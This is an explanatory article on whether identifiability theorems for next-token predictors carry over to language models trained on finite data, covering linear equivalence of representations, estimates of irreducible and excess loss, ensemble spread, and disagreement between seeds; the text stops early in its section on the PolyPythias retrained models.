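# Do identifiability theorems apply to language models trained on finite data?

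## What do identifiability theorems prove about next-token predictors?

Most current language models predict text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns the tokens so far (the context) into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and uses it to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Identifiability theory, which comes from statistics, studies when a model's observable output determines its hidden parts. Its central result for next-token predictors is that two models with exactly the same output probabilities in every context must have the same representations up to a linear change of coordinates. Separately trained models almost never agree exactly, so the theorem does not directly apply to them, and how much of it carries over depends on what the proof uses.

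### Embeddings, unembeddings and loss

*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) treats next-token prediction as a classification problem, with contexts as the items to classify and tokens as the classes. After "the cat sat on the", for instance, "mat", "floor" and "couch" are all reasonable answers. A large network first turns the context x into a vector f(x) of m numbers, the embedding. The output layer holds one vector of the same length for each token y, the unembedding g(y). The dot product of the two is the token's logit, an unnormalised score, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive probabilities that sum to one:

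$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}$$

The number m is the width of the representation. Every pair (f, g) of this form belongs to the model class that the theorems cover, whatever network computes f. The many models that add a constant bias to each logit also belong to this class, because one can append a 1 to every embedding and each logit's bias to the corresponding unembedding, which gives a formula of the same form.

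In the identifiability literature, the embedding is f(x), the last vector before the output layer. Elsewhere, "embedding" can also mean the vector that represents a token at the network's input. These input vectors are distinct from the unembeddings. *Representational Capacity* (2026) compared the two in several models that store them separately and found them largely orthogonal.

Developers train a model by lowering its cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p(y|x) over the tokens that actually came next. Even a perfect predictor has some loss, because text is not fully predictable. Suppose the true probabilities after "the cat sat on the" were 0.67 for "mat", 0.24 for "floor" and 0.09 for "couch". A model with exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 0.83 nats at this context (the nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). A model with the probabilities 0.42, 0.33 and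 0.25 has a loss 0.14 nats higher. That extra amount is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model's distribution q from the true distribution p:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}$$

The perfect predictor's average loss over contexts is the irreducible loss. A model's excess loss is the average KL divergence between the true distribution and the model's. This divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so two models with no excess loss both match the true distribution and therefore each other.

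### The theorem and its proof

A parameter is identifiable, in the textbook sense, if different values of it always produce different distributions. The weights of a neural network are not identifiable in this sense, because swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their connections, changes the weights but leaves every output the same. Two papers therefore examine the identifiability of the functions f and g instead. *ICE-BeeM* (Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues, 2020) covers continuous variables, and *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) covers the softmax form above, which includes GPT-2 and GPT-3.

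Both results require a diversity condition. A model meets it if its embeddings f(x), taken over all contexts x, span the whole m-dimensional space, and so do the unembedding differences d(y) = g(y) − g(y₀), where y₀ is any fixed reference token. The differences can span the space only if there are at least m + 1 tokens. The smallest GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and a width of m = 768, so it has enough tokens, but this does not show whether a given body of text meets the condition.

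The sharpest statement of the theorem comes from Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. Take two models (f, g) and (f′, g′) with the same tokens and the same width, at least one of which meets the diversity condition. They assign the same probability to every token in every context if and only if there is an invertible matrix A with

$$f(x)=A\,f'(x),\qquad d(y)=A^{-\top}d'(y)$$

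for every x and y. The proof is short. Dividing two softmax probabilities cancels the denominator, which leaves

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)}=f(x)\cdot d(y).$$

If the two models have equal probabilities, the left-hand sides agree, so f(x)·d(y) = f′(x)·d′(y) for every context and token. Now let (f, g) be the model that meets the diversity condition, and choose m tokens whose differences d(y) are linearly independent. Put these differences side by side as the columns of a square matrix L, and the other model's differences for the same tokens into L′. The m equations become one linear system:

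$$L^{\top}f(x)=L'^{\top}f'(x)$$

L is invertible by the choice of tokens, so f(x) = A f′(x) with A = L^{−⊤}L′^⊤. Neither L nor L′ depends on x, so A is the same for every context. A is invertible because the vectors f(x) = A f′(x) span the whole space. Substituting f = A f′ into the equality of dot products gives the relation between the unembeddings. Conversely, if two models are related in this way, A and its inverse transpose cancel in the dot product, so the logits differ at most by a constant that all tokens share, and softmax removes it.

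The argument does not refer to the inside of the network, so the conclusion would be the same if one model were a transformer and the other a recurrent network. Khemakhem and colleagues get a slightly weaker result, equality up to a linear map plus a fixed shift. In their models, the normalising constant depends on the variable that corresponds to the token, so it does not cancel in the ratio and leaves an added constant.

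A linear map preserves some properties of a representation but not others. If a flat boundary separates English from French contexts in one model, a flat boundary also separates them in the other, and parallel differences between vectors stay parallel. Distances, angles and the values of single coordinates can change. Khemakhem and colleagues also proved a stronger theorem, which allows only reordering, rescaling and shifting of the coordinates, under further conditions such as non-negative features. Embeddings in ordinary language models can be negative, so they don't meet that condition.

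### An example in one dimension

Suppose a model has width 1, so each embedding is a single number, and its vocabulary is "mat", "floor" and "couch", with unembeddings 1, 0 and −1. Context A, "the cat sat on the", has embedding 1, and context B, "the yoga teacher unrolled her", has embedding 2. The logits at A are 1, 0 and −1, which give the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 used above. The logits at B are 2, 0 and −2, which raise the probability of "mat" to 0.87.

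| Change to the model | f(A) | f(B) | Unembeddings | "mat" after A | "mat" after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 1, 0, −1 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Embeddings tripled, unembeddings divided by 3 | 3 | 6 | ⅓, 0, −⅓ | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Embeddings cubed | 1 | 8 | 1, 0, −1 | 0.67 | above 0.99 |
| Embeddings cubed, unembeddings divided by 4 | 1 | 8 | ¼, 0, −¼ | 0.42 | 0.87 |

Tripling the embeddings and dividing the unembeddings by three leaves every logit unchanged. Cubing the embeddings is nonlinear, and no choice of unembeddings can compensate for it. In the original model, contexts A and B have embeddings 1 and 2, and the log-odds of "mat" against "floor" are also 1 and 2, a ratio of 2. In the cubed model, the log-odds are 1 and 8 times the same unembedding difference, so their ratio is 8 for any nonzero difference. New unembeddings can therefore restore the original log-odds at A or at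 B, but not at both. Adding 1 to every embedding fails for the same reason, because it changes the ratio to 3/2.

In one dimension, two tokens are enough to determine the embeddings up to scale. The third token's unembedding must then scale by the same factor as those of the other two.

### Dropping the diversity condition

*All or None* (Marconato, Weichwald and colleagues, 2024) removed both the diversity condition and the requirement of equal width. It starts from the fact that a dot product depends only on the coordinates where both vectors are nonzero. Suppose every embedding has the form (s, w, 0) and every unembedding difference has the form (t, 0, v). The logit is then s·t, up to the usual constant, and does not depend on w or v. The coordinate w could therefore hold the context length, noise, or a strongly nonlinear function of s without changing the predictions.

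In general, let P_F be the orthogonal projection onto the span of the embeddings and P_G the orthogonal projection onto the span of the unembedding differences. Marconato and colleagues define M as the image of the product P_F P_G, and N as the orthogonal complement of its kernel. The logits depend only on the part of f(x) in M and the part of d(y) in N. M and N have the same dimension, which is called the model's effective complexity. In the example above, M and N are both the first coordinate axis, so the effective complexity is 1 although the width is 3.

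Marconato and colleagues prove that two next-token predictors of any widths have the same distribution if and only if they have the same effective complexity, and if invertible linear maps between the relevant subspaces carry the M-part and the N-part of one model onto those of the other while preserving dot products. They call this relation extended linear equivalence. If the widths are equal and the diversity condition holds, M and N fill the whole space and the theorem reduces to the older one. Effective complexity is a property of the distribution, since all models that produce the same distribution must share it.

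The theorem leaves everything outside M and N unconstrained. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that even when a predictor has the true token probabilities, its embeddings can vary in directions that don't change those probabilities after unembedding. A good loss therefore doesn't guarantee that methods that feed the embedding back into the model as a "continuous thought" instead of a token will work.

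Real models seem not to have large distortions outside M and N, although the theorem allows them. Marconato and colleagues discuss a well-known regularity: the vector from "easy" to "easiest" runs parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest". Their theorem guarantees that equivalent models share such parallels, but only inside N. Yet researchers keep finding parallels after principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Large distortions outside M and N would dominate those directions and hide the pattern. Either the diversity condition happens to hold at the widths that developers choose, or the architecture and training algorithm tend to produce representations without such distortions, and we cannot tell which from the theorem.

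### Earlier layers and other vocabularies

A transformer computes a sequence of hidden states, one per layer, and only the last, f(x), enters the softmax formula. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) reserves the word "embedding" for the last layer and uses "representation" for all of them. The linear identifiability theorem does not constrain the hidden states of earlier layers. Two networks can compute the same f through different intermediate states. For example, one might apply a nonlinear transformation after its tenth layer and undo it in the eleventh. This matters in practice because much interpretability research studies middle layers.

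Nelson, Fumero and colleagues narrowed it in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (2026). They consider models with identifiable outputs and assume that the map from a middle layer to those outputs is smooth and invertible, and that it locally stretches or shrinks distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. Two such models then have middle-layer representations that match, up to rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

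$$\varepsilon = c_D\sqrt{2L+L^2}\;\Delta,$$

where c_D and Δ are constants that do not depend on the model. The square root makes this a demanding guarantee. A distortion of only 1 per cent (L = 0.01) already allows an error of 0.14 times the product of the constants. Nelson and colleagues concede that the distortion condition is hard to test on real networks.

The proof requires both models to have the same vocabulary, because it compares the probabilities they assign to the same token y. Marconato and colleagues relax the requirement that the models have the same width, but not this one. If "couch" is a single token in one model and two tokens in another, the models assign probabilities to different sets of outcomes, so the premise that their distributions are equal has no meaning. Most comparisons between models from different developers have this problem.

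### Statistical and structural identifiability

Two models can learn the same representation even if it doesn't match the latent variables that generated the data. Nelson and colleagues therefore distinguish statistical from structural identifiability, which earlier papers often blurred. A representation is statistically identifiable if every exact minimiser of the expected loss yields the same representation, up to a stated class of maps such as linear ones. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches the latent variables that generated the data, up to a stated class of maps. Nelson and colleagues trace the statistical sense to mathematical statistics and the structural sense to econometrics, where Koopmans and Reiersøl asked in 1950 whether observed data could have come from only one underlying structure.

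A model's parameters can be statistically identifiable even when the model cannot represent the true relation. Suppose the true relation is y = x² plus noise, with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we fit a straight line by least squares. With unlimited data, every fit gives y = x − 1/6, so the slope and intercept are identifiable. This line is the closest one to the parabola, but it is not the true relation.

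The linear identifiability theorem is a statistical result with no latent variables, so it does not show that any direction in the embedding space represents tense or sentiment in the process that produced the text. Other theorems do cover latent concepts, but they add assumptions about how the text was generated.

### What "asymptotic" covers

Roeder and colleagues write that "identifiability is a property of a model class" and that models reach it only in the limit of data and compute. These are separate claims. The theorem doesn't involve data. It assumes that two models have the same distribution, p = p′, and derives its conclusion by algebra. Data and compute affect only whether two trained models ever satisfy that assumption. The usual argument, which Marconato and colleagues spell out, is that if both models maximise the expected log-likelihood and both can represent the true distribution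 of text, then both must match it, and therefore each other.

Learning theory divides the ways in which this can fail into three. Write p* for the true distribution, p_C for the best model in the class, p_n for the model in the class with the lowest loss on the n training examples, and p̂ for the model that training actually delivers. With ℓ for the expected loss on new text, the excess loss is a sum of three differences, in the form that *A Survey on Large-scale Machine Learning* (2020) uses:

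$$\ell(\hat p)-\ell(p^*)=\underbrace{\ell(p_C)-\ell(p^*)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{\ell(p_n)-\ell(p_C)}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{\ell(\hat p)-\ell(p_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

Approximation error arises because the model class does not contain the true distribution, estimation error because the data are finite, and optimisation error because training stops before reaching the minimum. Earlier theory considered only the trade-off between the first two, and *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007) added optimisation error. *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) explains that a larger class lowers the approximation error but can raise the estimation error, while more data lowers the estimation error but means that a given optimisation error takes more computation to reach.

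The optimisation term in this sum can be negative, since a model whose training is stopped early may do better on new text than one that fits the training text perfectly. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, avoid this by measuring optimisation error on the training loss. They then bound the expected excess loss by the sum of the approximation error, the expected optimisation error, and twice the expected largest gap between training loss and true loss across all models in the class.

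For language models, approximation error has two sources that more training cannot remove. One is width, because a model of width m can vary only m log-odds independently, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 49,999. In the one-dimensional example, the log-odds of "mat" against "floor" and of "floor" against "couch" are always equal, so no embedding can make "floor" the most likely token. Khemakhem and colleagues proved that their continuous models can approximate any strictly positive density on a compact domain arbitrarily closely, but only if the width can grow. The other source is the exponential in the softmax, which never gives a token probability zero. If some continuations of real text are strictly impossible, a model can approach the true distribution without ever reaching it, and an exact optimum may not exist.

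Two models can agree despite approximation error. Nelson and colleagues argue that a model class can be statistically identifiable without containing the truth, as long as it contains a unique best approximation, as with the straight line and the parabola. But their uniqueness condition treats the unembeddings as fixed, and training adjusts those too. Suppose there are three tokens and three equally common contexts, and each context gives a different token probability 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. A model of width 1 has to place the tokens on a line, and the token in the middle can never be the most probable one. By symmetry, the loss is the same whichever token is in the middle. Two runs with unlimited data and perfect optimisation can therefore put different tokens there, and then their embeddings are not multiples of each other. So a model that is too narrow for its data can lose statistical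 identifiability through approximation error alone.

Roeder and colleagues ran a simulation that isolates the other two errors, which come from finite data and imperfect training. They trained a small network with a two-dimensional embedding to sort points in the plane into 18 classes, then used it to produce the labels for a new task. Two networks with the same architecture learned this task from different random starting weights. Because both could represent the true label distribution exactly, only those two errors could make their representations differ by more than a linear map. Their mean canonical correlation (mean CCA), a similarity score that is 1 when two representations are linear images of each other, rose to its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. The two errors can't be isolated this way in language models, because nobody knows the true distribution of text and all three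 errors are present together.

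## How far above the lowest possible loss are trained models?

Anyone with access to a model's token probabilities can measure its loss on new text. It is harder to determine how far that loss exceeds the irreducible loss, because nobody can observe the irreducible loss. For the best model in the sample used by *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026), the paper's estimate is consistent with an excess of anywhere from zero to about 0.35 nats per token. The excess is clearly above zero for weaker models.

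### Why the irreducible loss is unknown

A model's loss is the sum of the irreducible loss and its excess loss. With p for the true next-token distribution, q for the model's, X for the context, Y for the next token and H(Y|X) for the irreducible loss, this reads

$$L(q)=H(Y\mid X)+\mathbb{E}_X\,\mathrm{KL}(p_X\,\|\,q_X).$$

One can measure L(q) without knowing p by averaging −log q over the tokens that actually came next in real text, which is a sample from p. Since KL divergence is never negative, the result is an upper bound on H(Y|X), and testing more models only gives more upper bounds. A lower bound would require knowing p itself, which can't be found by counting. Short phrases like "the cat sat on the" recur often enough to count what follows them, but a context of several hundred words usually occurs only once.

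We also can't tell from a model's own uncertainty how far its loss is above the minimum. A model is calibrated if, for example, the tokens to which it gives a probability of 70 per cent come next 70 per cent of the time. The average entropy of a fully calibrated model's predictions equals its loss, however poor the model is. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a predictor that ignores the context and always outputs the overall token frequencies. It is perfectly calibrated but misses nearly all the information that the context contains about the next token.

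Real models are close to calibrated. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues corrected the predictions of 45 public models using only the predictions themselves, not the context, and lowered the loss by less than 0.34 per cent. A better correction might lower it further, but the result suggests that most of the excess loss comes from the models failing to use information in the context, which can't be detected from their predicted probabilities alone.

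### Extrapolating to a floor

The usual way to estimate the irreducible loss is to train models of increasing size and work out where the loss would level off. The best-known fit of this kind is the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

$$L(N,D)=E+aN^{-\alpha}+bD^{-\beta}$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero, leaving the constant E. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) therefore describes the law as converging to an irreducible floor. But every measured model lies on the part of the curve where loss is still falling, so the estimate of E depends on the curve keeping its shape far beyond the largest model in the fit.

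Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a variant of this method. They took 96 passages of long English prose from different sites in an August 2026 web crawl, choosing recent pages to reduce the chance that a model had already trained on them. Each model read up to 1,024 tokens of a passage, with the first 64 used only as context. To compare models with different tokenisers, they divided the total loss by the number of bytes of text predicted, where a byte of English is nearly always one character. This works because the losses on successive tokens add up to minus the log probability of the whole text, however the tokeniser splits it.

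They fitted the floor to 28 groups of models from five families:

- Pythia, trained on the Pile, a collection from 22 sources.
- DataDecide models trained on C4, which is cleaned web text.
- DataDecide models trained on Dolma, which mixes web text with books and code.
- Delphi, with three seeds at each of eleven sizes from 447 million to 9.7 billion parameters.
- Five pairs of similar-sized models from two generations of Qwen, 2.5 and 3.

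Within the first four families, the members of a group differ only in their seed. The Qwen pairs also differ in training data and procedure. For each family, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues modelled the average loss of a group as

$$\bar L(N)=E+AN^{-\alpha}+cN^{-\gamma}.$$

The last term is the disagreement between members, which they measured and fitted first. They then looked for the single E that minimized the errors across all five families, with a separate A and α for each family.

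The best fit put the irreducible loss, E, at 0.317 nats per byte, but values from 0.260 to 0.352 fitted nearly as well. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues capped this range at 0.334, the loss DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had achieved on the same text, because the irreducible loss can't exceed a loss that a model has already achieved. They treat the resulting range of 0.260 to 0.334 as a sensitivity range, not a confidence interval.

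The same procedure on older web text, the C4 validation set, gave a floor of 0.385 and a range of 0.320 to 0.417. The best model, GLM-4.5-Base, again set the upper end of the range.

### The excess of particular models

A model's excess loss is its measured loss minus a floor. The table lists the excess for six cases on the 2026 text, in nats per byte. The figures for Delphi and Pythia are averages over seeds.

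| Model | Loss | Excess if the floor is 0.260 | Excess if it is 0.317 | Excess if it is 0.334 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.334 | 0.074 | 0.016 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2-Base | 0.340 | 0.080 | 0.023 | 0.007 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.366 | 0.105 | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.395 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.061 |
| Delphi, 9.7 billion parameters | 0.446 | 0.186 | 0.129 | 0.113 |
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 0.588 | 0.328 | 0.271 | 0.254 |

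On these passages, the tokenisers of Pythia, Qwen and Delphi average 4.7 to 4.9 bytes per token. If DeepSeek's is similar, the excess of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base is about 0.35 nats per token at the lowest floor, 0.08 at the best-fitting one and zero at the highest. The excess is the average of log(p/q) over the tokens that actually occur, where p is the probability a perfect predictor would give the token and q is the probability the model gives it. With an excess of 0.35, the model therefore typically gives the actual next token about 70 per cent of the probability a perfect predictor would, and with 0.08, about 92 per cent.

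The table shows zero excess for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base because Ravanbakhsh and colleagues cap the range at the loss of the best model, which would give any model in that position a zero. The positive values for this model are no more reliable, because they depend on power laws fitted to models of at most 15 billion parameters and extrapolated to one far ahead of them. The fit therefore doesn't settle whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has any excess.

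We can bound the excess loss of the other models without the extrapolation, because a model's excess is at least as large as its gap to any better model on the same text. Qwen2.5-72B has a loss 0.061 nats per byte higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, so its excess is at least that much, or about 0.29 nats per token. For the Pythia models, the excess is at least about 1.2 nats per token.

The fitted floor may also be too high, because the formula assumes that every family's excess would vanish if its models were large enough. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which dates from 2020, while the test pages date from 2026. A large enough Pythia model would learn the Pile's distribution, so its loss on the test pages would level off above their irreducible loss. Fitting a shared floor can count part of that gap as entropy, which would make every excess in the table too small.

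### Why averaging models lowers the loss

Separately trained models offer evidence of excess loss that needs no floor at all. Take S models and average their logits, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of their probabilities and rescaling it to sum to one:

$$q^{G}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_x}\prod_{s=1}^{S}q_s(y\mid x)^{1/S},\qquad Z_x=\sum_y\prod_{s=1}^{S}q_s(y\mid x)^{1/S}$$

Taking logarithms shows that this pool's loss on any next token is the members' average loss plus log Z. A geometric mean never exceeds the corresponding arithmetic mean, and the arithmetic means of the members' probabilities sum to 1 over all tokens, so Z is at most 1 and log Z is at most 0. Z equals 1 only if all members make the same prediction, so the pool has a lower loss than the members' average whenever they disagree.

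Suppose one model gives "mat" a probability of 0.8 and "floor" 0.2, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The geometric mean is 0.4 for each word, so their sum Z is 0.8 and the pool gives each word 0.5. If "mat" comes next, the two models' losses are 0.22 and 1.61 nats, an average of 0.92, while the pool's loss is 0.69. If "floor" comes next, the two models' losses swap, and the average and the pool's loss don't change. In both cases the pool's loss is lower than the average by −log 0.8, or 0.22 nats.

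Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call this gain, averaged over contexts, the spread of the ensemble. It equals the average KL divergence from the pool to its members. Since the pool's excess loss can't be negative, the average member's excess loss is at least as large as the spread. The average member is therefore not optimal, because the pool has a lower loss. In their experiments, eight Pythia models of 410 million parameters had an average loss of 0.588 nats per byte and a pooled loss of 0.562. For three Delphi models of 9.7 billion parameters, the figures were 0.446 and 0.435.

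If each of the S members has width m, the pool is a softmax model of width Sm, formed by concatenating the members' embeddings and, separately, their unembeddings, then dividing the logits by S. Perhaps no model of width m can make the pool's predictions, so a lower pooled loss doesn't mean that training failed to find the best model of that width. The spread is a lower bound on the total excess loss, and it doesn't separate approximation, estimation and optimisation error.

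### Disagreement and shared error

Whatever excess the pool still has is error that averaging doesn't remove, so the members' average excess splits into two parts:

$$\bar L-E=\underbrace{\bar L-L(q^G)}_{\text{disagreement}}+\underbrace{L(q^G)-E}_{\text{shared error}}$$

Both parts fall as models grow, roughly as powers of the number of parameters, but at different rates. The table gives the fitted exponents for a floor of 0.317, with the disagreement rescaled to estimate its value for a very large ensemble. The last row covers small byte-level models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained themselves.

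| Family | Exponent of disagreement | Exponent of shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.200 | 0.285 |
| DataDecide, C4 | 0.162 | 0.240 |
| DataDecide, Dolma | 0.152 | 0.256 |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 pairs | 0.118 | 0.276 |
| Delphi | 0.200 | 0.326 |
| Character-level models | 0.082 | 0.170 |

In the public families, a tenfold increase in size cuts the disagreement by 24 to 37 per cent and the shared error by 42 to 53 per cent. Halving the disagreement takes between 32 and about 360 times as many parameters. The power-law exponents behind these figures are rough. For example, including the two smallest Pythia models lowers that family's disagreement exponent from 0.200 to 0.138. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also could not tell whether the shared error or the total excess follows a power law, since both versions predicted the measured losses about equally well.

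Disagreement between seeds accounts for much less of the excess loss than error common to all seeds. Even with the floor at 0.334, the highest value in the retained range and so the one that gives the smallest total excess, disagreement makes up 8 per cent of the excess for the smallest Pythia models and 14 per cent for the largest Delphi models. Close agreement between seeds would therefore be weak evidence that they are close to the true distribution. The disagreement share grows with model size at any floor in the retained range, but with a floor of zero it would shrink with size in all the public families.

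More training text did little to reduce the disagreement. In the character-level models, disagreement hardly changed after about 25 bytes of training text per parameter. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues sorted positions in the text by how uncertain a fixed reference model was about them, and found that disagreement between Pythia seeds falls quickly with model size where the reference model is fairly certain, but slowly where it is uncertain. Disagreement was also larger on chess games, folk tunes, chemical formulas and formal proofs than on ordinary web text, sometimes several times larger. An average excess loss can therefore include many contexts in which a model is almost perfect and a few in which it is far off.

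A shared training history also reduces disagreement. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues copied partly trained character-level models and continued training the copies on the remaining data in a different order. Their fitted curve implies that copies made halfway through training disagree about 63 per cent less than independent runs. Agreement between public models that share their early training, such as DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1, is therefore less informative than agreement between independent runs.

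### When training text is limited

The asymptote of a scaling curve need not be the irreducible loss, even if the curve fits well. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) studied how low the loss can go when text is scarce and computation is unlimited. The models were trained on only 200 million tokens of web text. With standard settings they overfitted, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Strengthening weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to as much as about 30 times its usual level solved this. The loss then fell steadily as model size increased, and a power law fitted to four sizes levelled off at 3.43.

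They trained several models of 300 million parameters each and averaged their logits. Averaging three models brought the loss below 3.43, the predicted loss of a single model of unlimited size. As the number of models grew, the fitted loss levelled off at 3.34, or at 3.27 when they chose the training settings to suit the ensemble. If 3.27 is right, the single-model limit of 3.43 is at least 0.16 above the irreducible loss of that text.

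In the Chinchilla formula, the loss approaches E + bD^{−β} as N grows with D fixed, and the second term is large when D is only 200 million tokens. So single models trained this way cannot reach the lowest possible loss, however large they are. Kim and colleagues explain the ensemble's advantage using the work of Allen-Zhu and Li, who studied data in which any one of several features is enough to classify most examples. On such data, a single run tends to learn only some of the features, and separate runs learn different ones. If language models behave the same way, the members of such an ensemble also differ in what they represent.

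With more text, the advantage of ensembles mostly disappears at present sizes. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared ensembles with single models that had the same total number of parameters or the same training cost, and on ordinary text most ensembles had the higher loss. Because disagreement shrinks more slowly than the total excess, their fitted laws predict that ensembles will eventually have the lower loss. For pairs of Pythia models trained on a fixed amount of text, the predicted crossing point is between 3 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters per member, too wide a range to be of much use.

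### The floor depends on the context

Irreducible loss is not a constant of the English language. It is the uncertainty that remains given what the predictor can see. Majumdar writes C for relevant information that is missing from the input, such as an author's plans or a document that nobody supplied. If the predictor could see C as well, the irreducible loss would fall by the mutual information between C and the next token:

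$$H(Y\mid X)-H(Y\mid X,C)=I(C;Y\mid X)$$

Earlier text is the most obvious kind of missing information. Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English by having people guess the next letter, and he thought the entropy per character levelled off after about 100 characters of context. Hilberg later argued that the same data fit an entropy falling in proportion to one over the square root of the context length, which would approach zero as the context grows.

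Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated the guessing game with four language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. At each context length they measured the average of −log q, which is the loss, though they call it the code length. On web text and English Wikipedia, the loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters, close to the longest context they tried. On poetry, it seemed to level off. Beyond 1,000 characters of web text, three of the four models agreed almost perfectly.

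The code length is only an upper bound on the conditional entropy, so it could fall with longer contexts even if the entropy didn't, because the models might be further from the optimum at short contexts than at long ones. Scheibner and colleagues therefore looked for long-range structure without using a model. They counted pairs of characters at a given distance in about a billion samples and found a small but significant dependence between characters thousands of positions apart. This supports the view that distant text helps prediction, although a chain of short-range links could also produce such a correlation. In *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, De Giuli (2026) derives a similar dependence on context length from randomly generated grammars, so the effect may be a general consequence of hierarchical structure.

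Estimates of the lowest possible loss are much lower for long contexts than for short ones. De Giuli gives about 1.3 bits per character as the established figure for English with roughly 100 characters of context. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate a floor of 0.46 bits (0.317 nats) per byte with up to 1,024 tokens of context, or nearly 5,000 characters. The texts and methods also differ, so context doesn't explain the whole gap. The 0.46-bit floor applies only to contexts of up to 1,024 tokens, so a model that reads a whole book could have a lower loss on its later pages without contradicting the fit.

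Training also lags at long contexts. As Scheibner and colleagues trained their own 1.7-billion-parameter model, its loss at short contexts soon came close to its final value, while its loss at long contexts improved much more slowly. A model that has almost converged on short passages may still be far from its optimum on long ones.

### Is there a true distribution of text?

The argument so far assumes a true distribution p. *When Is Next-Token Prediction Useful?* (2026) raises the objection that heterogeneous text has no single true distribution. Web pages, source code, poems and chat logs come from different processes, and if no single process produced them all, there may be no p to use in the KL divergence.

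Different processes can still define a single distribution once we specify how to sample from them. If we pick a document at random from a collection, then a position in it, every pair of context and next token has a definite probability, and so does each token given its context. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) describes text in this way. In its model, each document has a randomly drawn latent context that determines its next-word probabilities. In its example, a scene takes place in a bar, and a predictor without that information must also assign some probability to a "three course menu".

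With c for the latent context, the distribution that a model has to learn is an average:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_c p(c\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,c)$$

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) uses this average for text from a mixture of grammars, and *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) uses a similar one for texts by speakers with different beliefs about the world. Suppose half of a collection is children's books and half is news, and a certain context is three times as common in the books. The context then comes from a book with probability 0.75. If "mat" follows it with probability 0.9 in the books and 0.3 in the news, then "mat" still has a single probability in the mixed collection, 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75.

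Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, studies a mixture of two such regimes and finds a different fault. Even an ideal predictor of the average can be overconfident when the context happens to fit the wrong regime, and better optimisation would not correct this. This is a reason to doubt whether the average is a good thing to learn, but the analysis assumes that the average exists.

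The objection is stronger for the choice of population. The floors of 0.317 for recent web pages and 0.385 for C4 differ by more than the estimated excess of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base at the best-fitting floor. Developers also mix web text, code and books in proportions they choose. Two models trained on different mixtures have different targets, so their predictions would differ even if both reached the optimum.

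If we took all existing text as the population, nearly every long context would occur only once, so the next token would be certain, the irreducible loss would be close to zero, and the optimal predictor would have memorised everything. To get an irreducible loss like 0.317, we have to define p over text that people might have written as well as text that they did write. This idealisation is reasonable and common in statistics, but no amount of data determines such a p uniquely.

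This objection doesn't affect the linear identifiability theorem, because the theorem compares two models' distributions with each other and doesn't involve the true distribution p. Ensemble spread doesn't involve p either, since it depends only on the members' predictions. But the usual reason for expecting the theorem's premise to hold does involve p, because it assumes that two well-trained models both match p and therefore match each other. Models with a clear excess loss have not matched p, so whether they agree with each other has to be measured separately.

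## Do separately trained models predict the same next-token distribution?

Separately trained models do not predict the same distribution, even when only the random seed differs. Two 410-million-parameter models trained with the same architecture, text and settings differ by a KL divergence of about 0.1 bits per byte, and the divergence is much larger at some words than at others. Models in public use also differ because developers train them further towards goals other than matching text.

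### The same model trained ten times

Much of the evidence comes from one set of models. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained the Pythia models with nine new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Including the original runs, there are ten models per size. Every run used the same settings and about 300 billion tokens of the Pile. The seed changed the initial weights and how the software packed documents into training sequences.

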